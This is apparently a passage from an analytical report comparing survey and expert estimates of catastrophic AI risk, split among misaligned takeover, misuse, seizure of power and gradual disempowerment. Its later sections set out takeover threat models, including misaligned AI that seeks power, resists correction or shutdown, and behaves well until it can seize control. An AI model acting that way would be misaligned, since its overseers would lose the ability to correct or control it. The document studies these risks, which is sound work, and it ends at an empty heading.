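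Concern ratings are better evidence of how many people share a worry. Nearly three quarters of the researchers who answered thought that AI-made weapons in the hands of dangerous groups deserved substantial concern, so worry about misuse extends well beyond people who study catastrophic risk.

### Loss of control scored higher than AI as a whole

In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They worded the question in three ways and showed each respondent only one.

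| Cause named in the question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Respondents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Any catastrophe caused by an inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so the estimate for loss of control should be no higher than the estimate for AI advances overall. It was higher in both years. Dividing the 2023 means would give loss of control a 120% share of the total risk, and dividing the medians would give it 200%.

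Different people gave these two answers, which would be contradictory coming from one person. The organisers assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should have held nearly the same views on average. With groups of this size and answers this varied, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 3.2 points between the 2023 means less than once in a hundred surveys.

The wording probably raised the answers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a specific story more probable than the broader event that includes it, because the details make it easier to imagine. An inability to control AI suggests how things go wrong, so it is easier for respondents to picture than "future AI advances".

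Another question in the survey had an even larger effect in the other direction. Almost every respondent also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for extremely bad was 9%, less than half the mean for the question about control. The answers ought to have been higher than those in the table, because the category is at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment and respondents had to assume that such AI would exist. Perhaps people gave the worst outcome a lower probability when they also had to assign probabilities to four others.

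The wording of a question can change the mean by a factor of two, which is as large as many of the differences between authors' divisions of AI risk. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. Estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for rare events.

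Even if the two answers had been consistent, they would not have separated misaligned takeover from other risks, because a respondent could count a war between automated weapons, or a stolen model in the hands of terrorists, as an inability to control AI.

### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), the organisers invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the general extinction question was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

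The median had doubled since 2023, while the mean had risen by only about 2 points. Many people answer such questions with round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents already gave at least 10%, depending on which of the three wordings they saw. In the new survey, 51% did so across all three wordings combined, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

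The combined mean for the three wordings was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general question, so the other two wordings must have averaged roughly 18% between them. The question about control may still have produced higher answers, offset by lower answers to the hundred-year question.

The order of concerns had hardly changed. False information worried 83% of respondents, and manipulation of public opinion worried 77%. Dangerous groups, authoritarian control and inequality each worried between 69% and 72%. Powerful AI with badly set goals worried 46%, and AI that causes a catastrophe worried 43%. The top two concerns each fell by 2 or 3 points after 2023 while estimates of the probability of extinction rose, so concern ratings and probabilities don't necessarily move together.

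Portfolio also describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The question was open-ended, so respondents wrote whatever came to mind. The 3% doesn't contradict a 10% estimate of extinction risk, because someone who gives that estimate can still worry more about fraud or bias in their daily work.

According to its organisers, the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues the survey recruited from. The answers are also nearly two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

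### An extinction question without a mechanism

The general extinction question does not specify how AI would cause the catastrophe. A respondent who answers 10% may be thinking of a rogue system, an engineered pandemic, a dictator with a robot army or nothing definite at all. Such an answer cannot be divided by source, and critics can object that it is hard to check because it contains no steps that anyone could show to be wrong.

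The 2023 survey was criticised for its conclusions about extinction, including in an American popular science magazine article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends its methods in *FAQ*. She responds there to the objection that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI. She replies that people have often claimed nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and that even uncertain guesses from experts are enough to disprove this. She also argues that policymakers have to act on guesses anyway, and that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. She doesn't consider the numbers reliable, and would rather they prompt more careful analysis than have anyone act on the exact figures.

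This is a good defence of asking the question. If the median researcher gives extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance, the public has no reason to assume that experts are confident of safety. But her defence applies only to the total risk. A researcher's vague guess can show that they are worried even if they couldn't name the cause, but they would have to name causes to divide the risk by source.

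Some critics suspect that people who are worried about AI were more likely to take part in the survey. Grace points out that the invitation did not mention risk, that only 10.3% of respondents described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, and that the median was still 5% among those who had given the subject little or no thought. That is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result. But it also means that many answers came from people who had talked about the subject a few times at most, and few of them can have had a considered view on whether misalignment or misuse was the greater danger.

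### Specialists rate 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about each cause separately. They ran a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The study ran from September to November 2025 and included 272 experts from 37 countries, among them AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists.

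For each risk in their field, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections, and once assuming that they would add practical, cost-effective ones. Unlike a concern rating, this method separates likelihood from severity.

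The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, along with misalignment for comparison.

| Risk | Average severity without new protections (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new protections | Chance of catastrophe with practical protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
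| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |
| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

Misalignment is outside the top five by average severity, yet its chance of catastrophe is well above that of false information and about the same as that of competitive dynamics. Averaging over all five severity levels gives a higher rank to harms that are almost sure to be fairly bad. Suppose experts give one risk a 12% chance of being catastrophic, 38% severe, 35% substantial, 10% minor and 5% negligible. On a scale from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, it averages 3.42. A second risk, with a 17% chance of being catastrophic, 17% severe, 26% substantial, 20% minor and 20% negligible, averages only 2.91. The second risk is more likely to be catastrophic but ranks lower because it is also more likely to be minor or negligible.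 Misalignment may have a profile like the second risk's, and for readers interested in catastrophes the probabilities are more useful than the ranking.

The order of the top risks isn't firm either. The first and fifth differ by only 0.05 points in average severity. Saeri and colleagues' uncertainty ranges for the chances of catastrophe also overlap heavily, with 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation.

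At the end of the survey, all the experts saw the full list and chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Misalignment was again outside the top five. Opinion was widely spread, and nearly three quarters of the experts did not choose even the top-ranked risk.

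### Why the 24 probabilities do not add up

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody adds new protections. Those 18 figures add up to at least 180%, so the risks cannot be mutually exclusive. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one of the catastrophes occurs, and they warn against inferring it from the results because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The 17% for misalignment therefore cannot be converted into a share of the total risk.

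Some of the categories also cover the same events. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation, whether the cause is a malicious person, a misaligned system or an ordinary failure. A misaligned AI that took over the world would fit that category at least as well as the one called misalignment. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers release unsafe systems, which is more a cause of other disasters than a separate kind of disaster. Anyone dividing risk among the four sources would have to reassign most of both categories, and Saeri and colleagues' figures don't show how to do that.

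Different experts also rated different risks, because they judged severity only in areas where they said they had relevant knowledge. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. If misalignment researchers are more alarmed about misalignment than environmental specialists are about environmental harm, some of the difference between those two figures comes from who answered. Asking experts to choose their three top concerns avoids this problem, because everyone saw every risk, but it measures concern instead of probability.

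The threshold for a catastrophe matters even more. In this study, examples include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something such as democracy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count, and so would human extinction. Such a low threshold favours misuse, because its figures would probably fall further than misalignment's if the question were about existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues suspect that permanent authoritarian rule should have counted as equivalent to over 100 million deaths, not one million. The five-year horizon also excludes any takeover after 2030, when many people expect systems capable of one to arrive.

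### A forecasting panel asks about larger disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers two thresholds, one much higher and one much lower. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

The lower threshold was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected these events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

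Deliberate weaponisation ranks surprisingly low compared with the Delphi study, where weapons and cyberattacks were the top concern. Much of the difference could come from the categories. Saeri and colleagues group weapons with cyberattacks, while the institute lists cyberattacks separately and finds them near the top. The low threshold also favours accidents. A faulty control system could black out a region and kill 50 people, but such an accident is unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity.

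That higher threshold was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts answered for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
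|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even in the rapid future, the 1% chance by 2030 is far below the 21.5% that Delphi experts gave to dangerous capabilities alone over nearly the same period. The two groups may not disagree much about what will happen, because the 1% is for a much larger disaster. It would kill 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold was one million deaths or $100 billion. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed 10% of humanity.

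The institute did calculate one share, that of AI in overall catastrophic risk. It divided each expert's estimated chance of an AI-related catastrophe by the same expert's estimated chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause. The median result was 67% in the rapid future and about 30% in the slow one. Taking both estimates from the same person avoids mixing answers from different groups. Dividing each expert's estimate for misalignment or misuse by their estimate for all AI-related catastrophe would produce the division that the other surveys lack, but the published results don't break down the 10% this way.

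Even the 67% depends on what experts mean by "AI-related". Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a war or pandemic might count toward AI's share even if AI only contributed to it. Others treated such disasters as separate risks.

A threshold based on deaths also leaves out any dictatorship that doesn't kill enough people to meet it. The panel's forecasts about democracy partly address this risk. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also become authoritarian,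 and a 5% chance that at least three would. Those who expected more authoritarian countries argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

These percentages cannot be used as estimates of the probability of a seizure of power, because a country can become authoritarian through elections and court appointments, with AI playing a minor role, and can later become democratic again.

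### Where the four sources appear

| Source | AI Impacts, 2024: substantial or extreme concern | Saeri and colleagues: chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new protections | Forecasting Research Institute: closest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Powerful AI with badly set goals, 46% | AI misalignment, about 17% | No separate figure |
| Misuse | Dangerous groups with powerful tools, 69% to 72% | Weapons and cyberattacks, 21.0% | Cyberattacks among the likeliest causes of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion |
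| Seizure of power | Authoritarian control of populations, 69% to 72% | Power centralisation, 18.0% | Two more large democracies become authoritarian by 2040, 25% if progress is rapid |
| Gradual disempowerment | Worsening inequality, 69% to 72% | Inequality and unemployment, above 10% | No separate figure |

The matches are looser toward the bottom of the table. Power centralisation in the Delphi study includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could rate it highly because of worries about monopolies rather than coups. Inequality is a poor substitute for gradual disempowerment because people can become less equal and still run their own governments. They can also lose influence while staying rich, as in the relative version of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

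Saeri and colleagues mention the gradual disempowerment argument when they discuss why power centralisation remains dangerous even with practical protections, so some of the 18% for power centralisation may belong to gradual disempowerment. They suspect that experts found it easier to picture a catastrophe caused by weapons than one caused by slow social change. If they are right, the study may also understate gradual disempowerment.

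## Which well-known figures cover misalignment only?

People who want a single number for AI risk often take it from a well-known researcher rather than a survey. Several of the most quoted numbers cover only, or almost only, misaligned takeover. The researchers usually say so, but people who repeat the numbers tend to leave that out.

### Carlsmith's 5%

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against people's intentions cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy at the time, split the argument into six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

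1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy: 65%
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems: 80%
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40%
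4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage: 65%
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not give new probabilities for the premises.

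Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to the original 5% for scenarios that don't satisfy every premise. For example, someone might build these systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. The extra points still cover only misaligned power-seeking. In a footnote, he excludes scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong people, as well as misalignment that causes a catastrophe without power-seeking. His figure therefore leaves out all misuse and seizure of power, and a small part of misalignment.

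Carlsmith's estimate includes some slow losses of control. He counts cases in which many competing systems together disempower humanity, and he notes that AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. These cases count if the systems have goals that nobody intended, but not if every system does what its owner wants, as can happen in gradual disempowerment.

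When Carlsmith posted the report for comment in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that 5% was far too low. That figure implied 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070, and Bensinger suspected that multiplying the probabilities of so many premises had pushed it down. Carlsmith replied that a three-premise version gave nearly the same answer (65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%). He also doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up more than about half of the risk, which would allow a figure of around 10%. He considered all these numbers tentative, and his low and high estimates were 0.1% and 40%.

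Carlsmith asked which scenarios he had missed, but set aside any that did not involve misaligned, power-seeking AI. Even if Bensinger had persuaded him to double or triple his 5% estimate, it would still have excluded the risk of terrorists or dictators using AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation of "the argument from power-seeking". That name describes what his estimate covers better than "AI risk" does.

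### Ord's 1 in 10

The philosopher Toby Ord's figure is harder to classify. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, he put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about 1 in 10. He started from a roughly even chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task would arrive in that time, so his figure implies a risk of about 1 in 5 if such AI arrives.

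The only row for AI in Ord's table of risks is "unaligned AI". MichaelA, a forum writer, pointed out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) that Ord doesn't seem to define the term precisely. Ord wrote that he had focused on an AI system seizing control because he found that the most plausible existential risk from AI. But he also mentioned "other threats", including a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, and said experts disagreed about which was the greatest.

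MichaelA saw three possible readings. The 1 in 10 might cover all these threats, it might cover only some because Ord considered the rest negligible, or it might cover only some because Ord did not estimate the rest. The second reading seems unlikely because the table includes a risk of one in a billion, and Ord presumably considered AI misuse more dangerous than that.

Some of the missing risk could be in other rows. An AI-assisted pandemic might belong under engineered pandemics, which Ord put at about 1 in 30. A permanent dictatorship might belong under "other anthropogenic risks", at 1 in 50, which includes dystopian scenarios along with nanotechnology and aliens. If Ord's 1 in 10 for AI covers only takeover, and AI plays a part in everything in those two rows, his total for AI would be about 15%, with roughly two thirds of it from misalignment. If the 1 in 10 already covers every AI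 risk, his total is 10% and his figure for misalignment is below that.

Ord's 10% is therefore most safely read as an upper limit on his estimate for misaligned takeover and a lower limit on his estimate for AI as a whole. This ambiguity is smaller than his stated uncertainty, since he warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

### A prize for one half of the problem

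In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that substantially changed its estimates about AI. One estimate was the chance that, if AGI is developed by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI. The fund started from 15%, a personal estimate by Nick Beckstead, who worked there. Entrants could win $500,000 for moving that figure to 7% or 35%, and the largest prize was for moving it below 3% or above 75%.

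The Future Fund named two "formidable new problems" in its announcement: loss of control to AI systems, and concentration of power among people with an edge in AI. It gave a probability only for the first, so it offered a prize only for that one. The fund also said it wanted to learn whether it should focus on "entirely different aspects of the problem". But an entrant could have proved that concentration of power was the greater danger without changing the fund's 15% estimate for loss of control.

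FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and Beckstead, who had resigned, thought it very unlikely that anyone would receive the money. Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest, with $225,000 for six winning entries. One of its two questions was how likely AGI was by 2043. The other, as in the earlier contest, covered existential catastrophe only through loss of control.

Beckstead's 15% is three times Carlsmith's original 5% mostly because it assumes that AGI arrives. Beckstead put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, with about twice as much weight on the start of that period as on its end, which implies roughly 42% by 2070. Without the assumption, his estimate falls to about 6% (15% of 42%), although his question sets no deadline for the catastrophe.

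### Bensinger's two questions

Bensinger claimed in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk above 10%. Another commenter offered to bet against him, so he ran a survey. He reached about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, 2021).

Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would turn out to be worth "drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

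- In the first it was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%.
- In the second it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The mean was about 40% and the median 30%.

Eleven of the 19 researchers (58%) from the organisations in Bensinger's original claim answered the first question with a probability above 10%. He had predicted 80%.

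Neither question had a deadline or assumed that AGI arrives. The second excludes any catastrophe in which AI does exactly what the people deploying it want, such as a terrorist attack or a dictatorship that relies on obedient AI. The first is less strictly limited to misalignment, because Bensinger asked people to compare the actual future with one in which humanity makes an enormous research effort. One respondent answered 10% to the first question, twice their answer to the second, because so much research might also prevent nuclear war or help people resist authoritarian rule.

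The outcome was also defined broadly. One respondent noted that a future far better than the present could still be drastically worse than it might have been. Another answered 50% to the second question but said the most plausible narrow reading would lower this to about 15%. The mean answers probably combine several different ideas of what had gone wrong.

### Shlegeris's 35%

The most recent of these figures covers a much shorter period. In an online discussion in 2026, a commenter asked Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction within ten years. Shlegeris replied that he thought an AI takeover in that time was about 35% likely, and he called takeover the main reason he expects huge numbers of deaths in those years. Other AI risks may also contribute to his expectation, but he gave no number for them.

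Shlegeris's ten-year period begins in 2026, whereas Christiano's 22% for takeover covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives. Part of Shlegeris's remaining 65% may therefore include futures in which powerful AI arrives later than he expects, or arrives near the end of his ten years and takes over afterwards.

| Estimate | Event | Horizon | Condition | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021: 5%, later above 10% | Existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None | AI that empowers the wrong people; misalignment without power-seeking |
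| Ord, 2020: 10% | Existential catastrophe from "unaligned AI" | 100 years | None | Possibly misuse and slow loss of control |
| Beckstead, 2022: 15% | Extinction or drastically curtailed potential through loss of control of AGI | None for the catastrophe | AGI by 2070 | Misuse; concentration of power |
| Bensinger's first question, 2021: mean 30%, median 20% | Drastically worse future through too little technical safety research | None | None | Anything that more research would not have prevented |
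| Bensinger's second question, 2021: mean 40%, median 30% | Drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers want | None | None | Harm from AI that does what its deployers want |
| Shlegeris, 2026: 35% | AI takeover | Ten years | None | Every AI catastrophe without a takeover |

### How a part becomes the total

The misalignment-only figure from Bensinger's survey can be mistaken for an estimate of total AI risk. He gave the precise questions, but the title of his post refers simply to "existential risk from AI". Someone who cites the title and the mean of the second question would report that safety researchers put total AI risk at 40%. The respondents might have given a higher figure if he had also asked about AI that obeys the wrong person.

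A second example is *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an explainer for general readers. To show that even low estimates are worrying, it cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel's estimate of a 0.4% existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. It describes his figure accurately but uses it as the low end of a range for AI risk as a whole.

The same explainer gives 0.4% as the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. This matches Garfinkel's number but is for a different event. The superforecasters' estimate covers extinction caused by AI in any way, including misuse, while Garfinkel's excludes misuse but can include a permanent loss of control that people survive.

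Experts can mix these figures up too. In the discussion of his draft, Carlsmith responded to a claim about catastrophes from technical problems with AI by listing the public estimates he remembered best. He included Ord's 10% and a 5% median from an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, although the survey did not specify a cause. He also gave Ord's horizon as 2100, but Ord's century runs until about 2120.

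Treating a misalignment estimate as an author's total estimate of AI risk understates the total, unless the author thinks every other risk is zero. The relative error is largest for small figures. If Garfinkel thought other AI risks added just 2 percentage points, his total would be 2.4%, six times the 0.4% people quote. Adding the same 2 points to a misalignment estimate of 10% would raise it by only a fifth.

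The next table shows a correction to a misalignment estimate of 10%. The figures for other risks are assumptions, and each bad future is counted under only one source of risk.

| Other AI risks | Total AI risk | Misalignment's share | Portion of the total missing from the 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 12% | 83% | 17% |
| 5 points | 15% | 67% | 33% |
| 15 points | 25% | 40% | 60% |

The last row is not extreme, since Christiano's risks other than takeover come to 24 points and Ngo's to about 7. Someone who quotes 10% for misalignment and someone who quotes 25% for all AI risk may therefore agree completely. But the correction requires the author's own figure for the other risks, which most authors in this section never published.

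Separate forecasts for misaligned takeover and for all AI catastrophe show takeover's share of the risk only if they cover the same period and make the same assumptions. The newsletter Future Matters reported two forecasts by a group called Samotsvety: 38% for an AI existential catastrophe if developers build AGI by 2070, and 25% for one through misaligned takeover by 2100. Dividing 25 by 38 suggests that takeover makes up about two thirds of the risk, but only the 38% figure assumes AGI. If the group thought AGI by 2070 was 80% likely, the 38% would become about 30% without that assumption, and takeover's share would be closer to four fifths. Even that is a rough guess, because the two forecasts have different deadlines.

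### Takeover is not extinction

The chance of a takeover also differs from the chance that everyone dies. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI took over, about half of all living people would die, and the chance of human extinction would be 25%. He counts forced changes to people's minds as deaths if they are bad enough, and counts extinction if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

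Greenblatt's 50% is the average share of people he expects to die across takeovers. He expects extinction in 25% of takeovers, which contributes 25 percentage points. In the other 75%, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 points.

Greenblatt's main reason to expect survivors is that keeping people alive would take AI very little time and few resources. If AI systems had all the power and no reason to spare anyone, they would kill everyone as a by-product of industrial growth, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But sparing humans would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources that AI could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI would have such a preference, or some outside incentive, strong enough to spare humans.

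He still gives industrial growth a 15% chance of causing extinction after a takeover. He adds about 4% for AI that actively wants to kill people and about 5% for deaths in the takeover itself, for instance if AI starts a pandemic to weaken its opponents.

Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with these numbers. Combined with his 35% chance of takeover, they give about a 9% chance of extinction (35% × 25%) and an expected death toll of about 17.5% of people (35% × 50%). Quoting his 35% as an extinction estimate therefore overstates the chance of extinction about fourfold. Even 9% is too high for the commenter's question, because Greenblatt expects most deaths within a few years of a takeover but thinks full extinction could take much longer.

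This conversion depends on a disputed guess about what AI would want. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. If that is right, and AI that doesn't care about humans would kill them all, at least 85% of takeovers would lead to extinction. Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover would then imply about a 30% chance of extinction.

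Greenblatt doesn't think the difference should change most people's decisions, because humans would lose power over their future even if everybody lived. Shlegeris's whole 35% counts toward a total for existential catastrophe, but only about 9 points of it count toward a total for extinction. The extinction total would also have to include the risk that people cause extinction with AI they control.

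## Why does misaligned takeover usually get the largest share?

Christiano, Ngo and the average respondent to the 2020 survey all attributed more of the risk to misaligned AI than to any other source, although Critch and a few others did not. To justify that ranking, an argument has to show that takeover is likelier than both the catastrophes that people cause on purpose and the ones that nobody intends. The five arguments below make that comparison, and a sixth explanation is that the ranking reflects who produces the estimates.

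### Motive

Hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, but MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to AI risk written mainly by Bensinger, argues that an AI could do it without wanting people dead. Companies want AI that can finish long, difficult projects, and an AI that is good at this keeps working toward its goal when something gets in the way. If nobody intended that goal, people who try to correct the AI or switch it off are obstacles. People also use land, energy and materials that the AI could use. An AI that was merely indifferent to people would then have reason to kill them, just as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it.

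The argument assumes that advanced AI will pursue goals persistently, that training will often give it the wrong ones, and that it will pursue them even if that means disempowering everyone. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the last assumption in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI might find power useful but not seek it, or seek far less than it would need to ruin humanity.

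Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument with a theorem. In a simplified case, suppose an agent can end up in any of five states, one of which is being switched off, and someone shuffles the values it gives them. Being switched off has the highest value in only one shuffle in five, so most possible goals favour staying on. Thorstad replaces the switched-off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only does something like counting sheep. If there are 100 of these states and four others, the same reasoning implies that about 96% of possible goals favour entering the network. This could mean that there is a very easy way to make AI safe, but more plausibly it means that counting possible goals reveals little about the goals that training produces, which removes much of the theorem's force as a prediction.

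Thorstad's evidence that AI will have better goals is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But MIRI expects a capable misaligned system to behave well until it has a real chance to take power, so a refusal in a chat is weak evidence against takeover. A commenter in another discussion accepted the comparison with humans but drew the opposite conclusion, that a single human with enough power and no concern for others probably would try to take control of humanity. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much AI systems will care about anything besides their main goals.

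Some people think alignment is going fairly well. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) writes that current models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people. He notes that developers reward this behaviour, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness. But he warns that future systems will get more of their training from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. He gives no probability of takeover.

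The reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, whose estimate for misaligned AI was 2.6%, does put numbers on this kind of optimism. The reviewer gives a 30% chance that ordinary training fails and a 30% chance that better methods then fail too, which makes a 9% chance that superintelligent agents end up catastrophically misaligned. If both figures were 100% and the reviewer's other steps stayed the same, the 2.6% would become about 29%. Misalignment would then rise from a quarter of the reviewer's total to 78%, so optimism about alignment is enough to keep it from having the largest share.

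The other half of the comparison is that few people want everyone dead. This is true but may not matter much, because even if only one person in ten million did, that would be about 800 people worldwide. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders at first only predicted the apocalypse, but after failing to win political power in 1990 they tried to bring it about. Police later found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people, yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen worries that AI will supply the competence that such groups have lacked.

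### Capability

A person who wants to destroy humanity also needs the means to do it. MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligent AI as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal, which gives them about two centuries of thinking a week. Physical experiments would slow them down, but MIRI still expects them to beat humanity as easily as a modern army would beat a medieval one. An AI like that would be the strongest actor in the world, so its own goals would matter more than those of the person using it.

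Christiano makes a related comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for despair. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that this is much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technologies. He also sees very little chance that people would keep meaningful control of their future with incredibly powerful unaligned AI running on a server farm.

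That claim is narrow because it leaves out coups and dictatorships, and it compares disempowerment with death. In his figures from a year later, takeover is far more likely than mass death from other causes, but a takeover in which most people die is only slightly more likely (11% against 9%).

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would respond. This is a reason to give seizure of power a small share. Governments would also resist an AI takeover, so it is some reason to doubt that too, unless the AI is much better than human plotters at hiding or acting quickly.

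Nielsen replies most directly to the capability argument. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligent AI confers, whether people or machines use it. If the strongest actor in the world is an AI that does what its owner wants, its owner has that strength. The capability argument is good evidence that an AI's goals will matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that they will differ from its owner's.

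Some people argue that misuse can threaten extinction only once AI is very powerful, by which time AI acting on its own goals is also dangerous. If so, misuse is never the only serious threat. But a system could be good enough at biology to help design a pandemic pathogen long before it could defeat armies and governments. Misuse's share depends more on the length of time between those two points than on how strong AI eventually becomes.

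### Order

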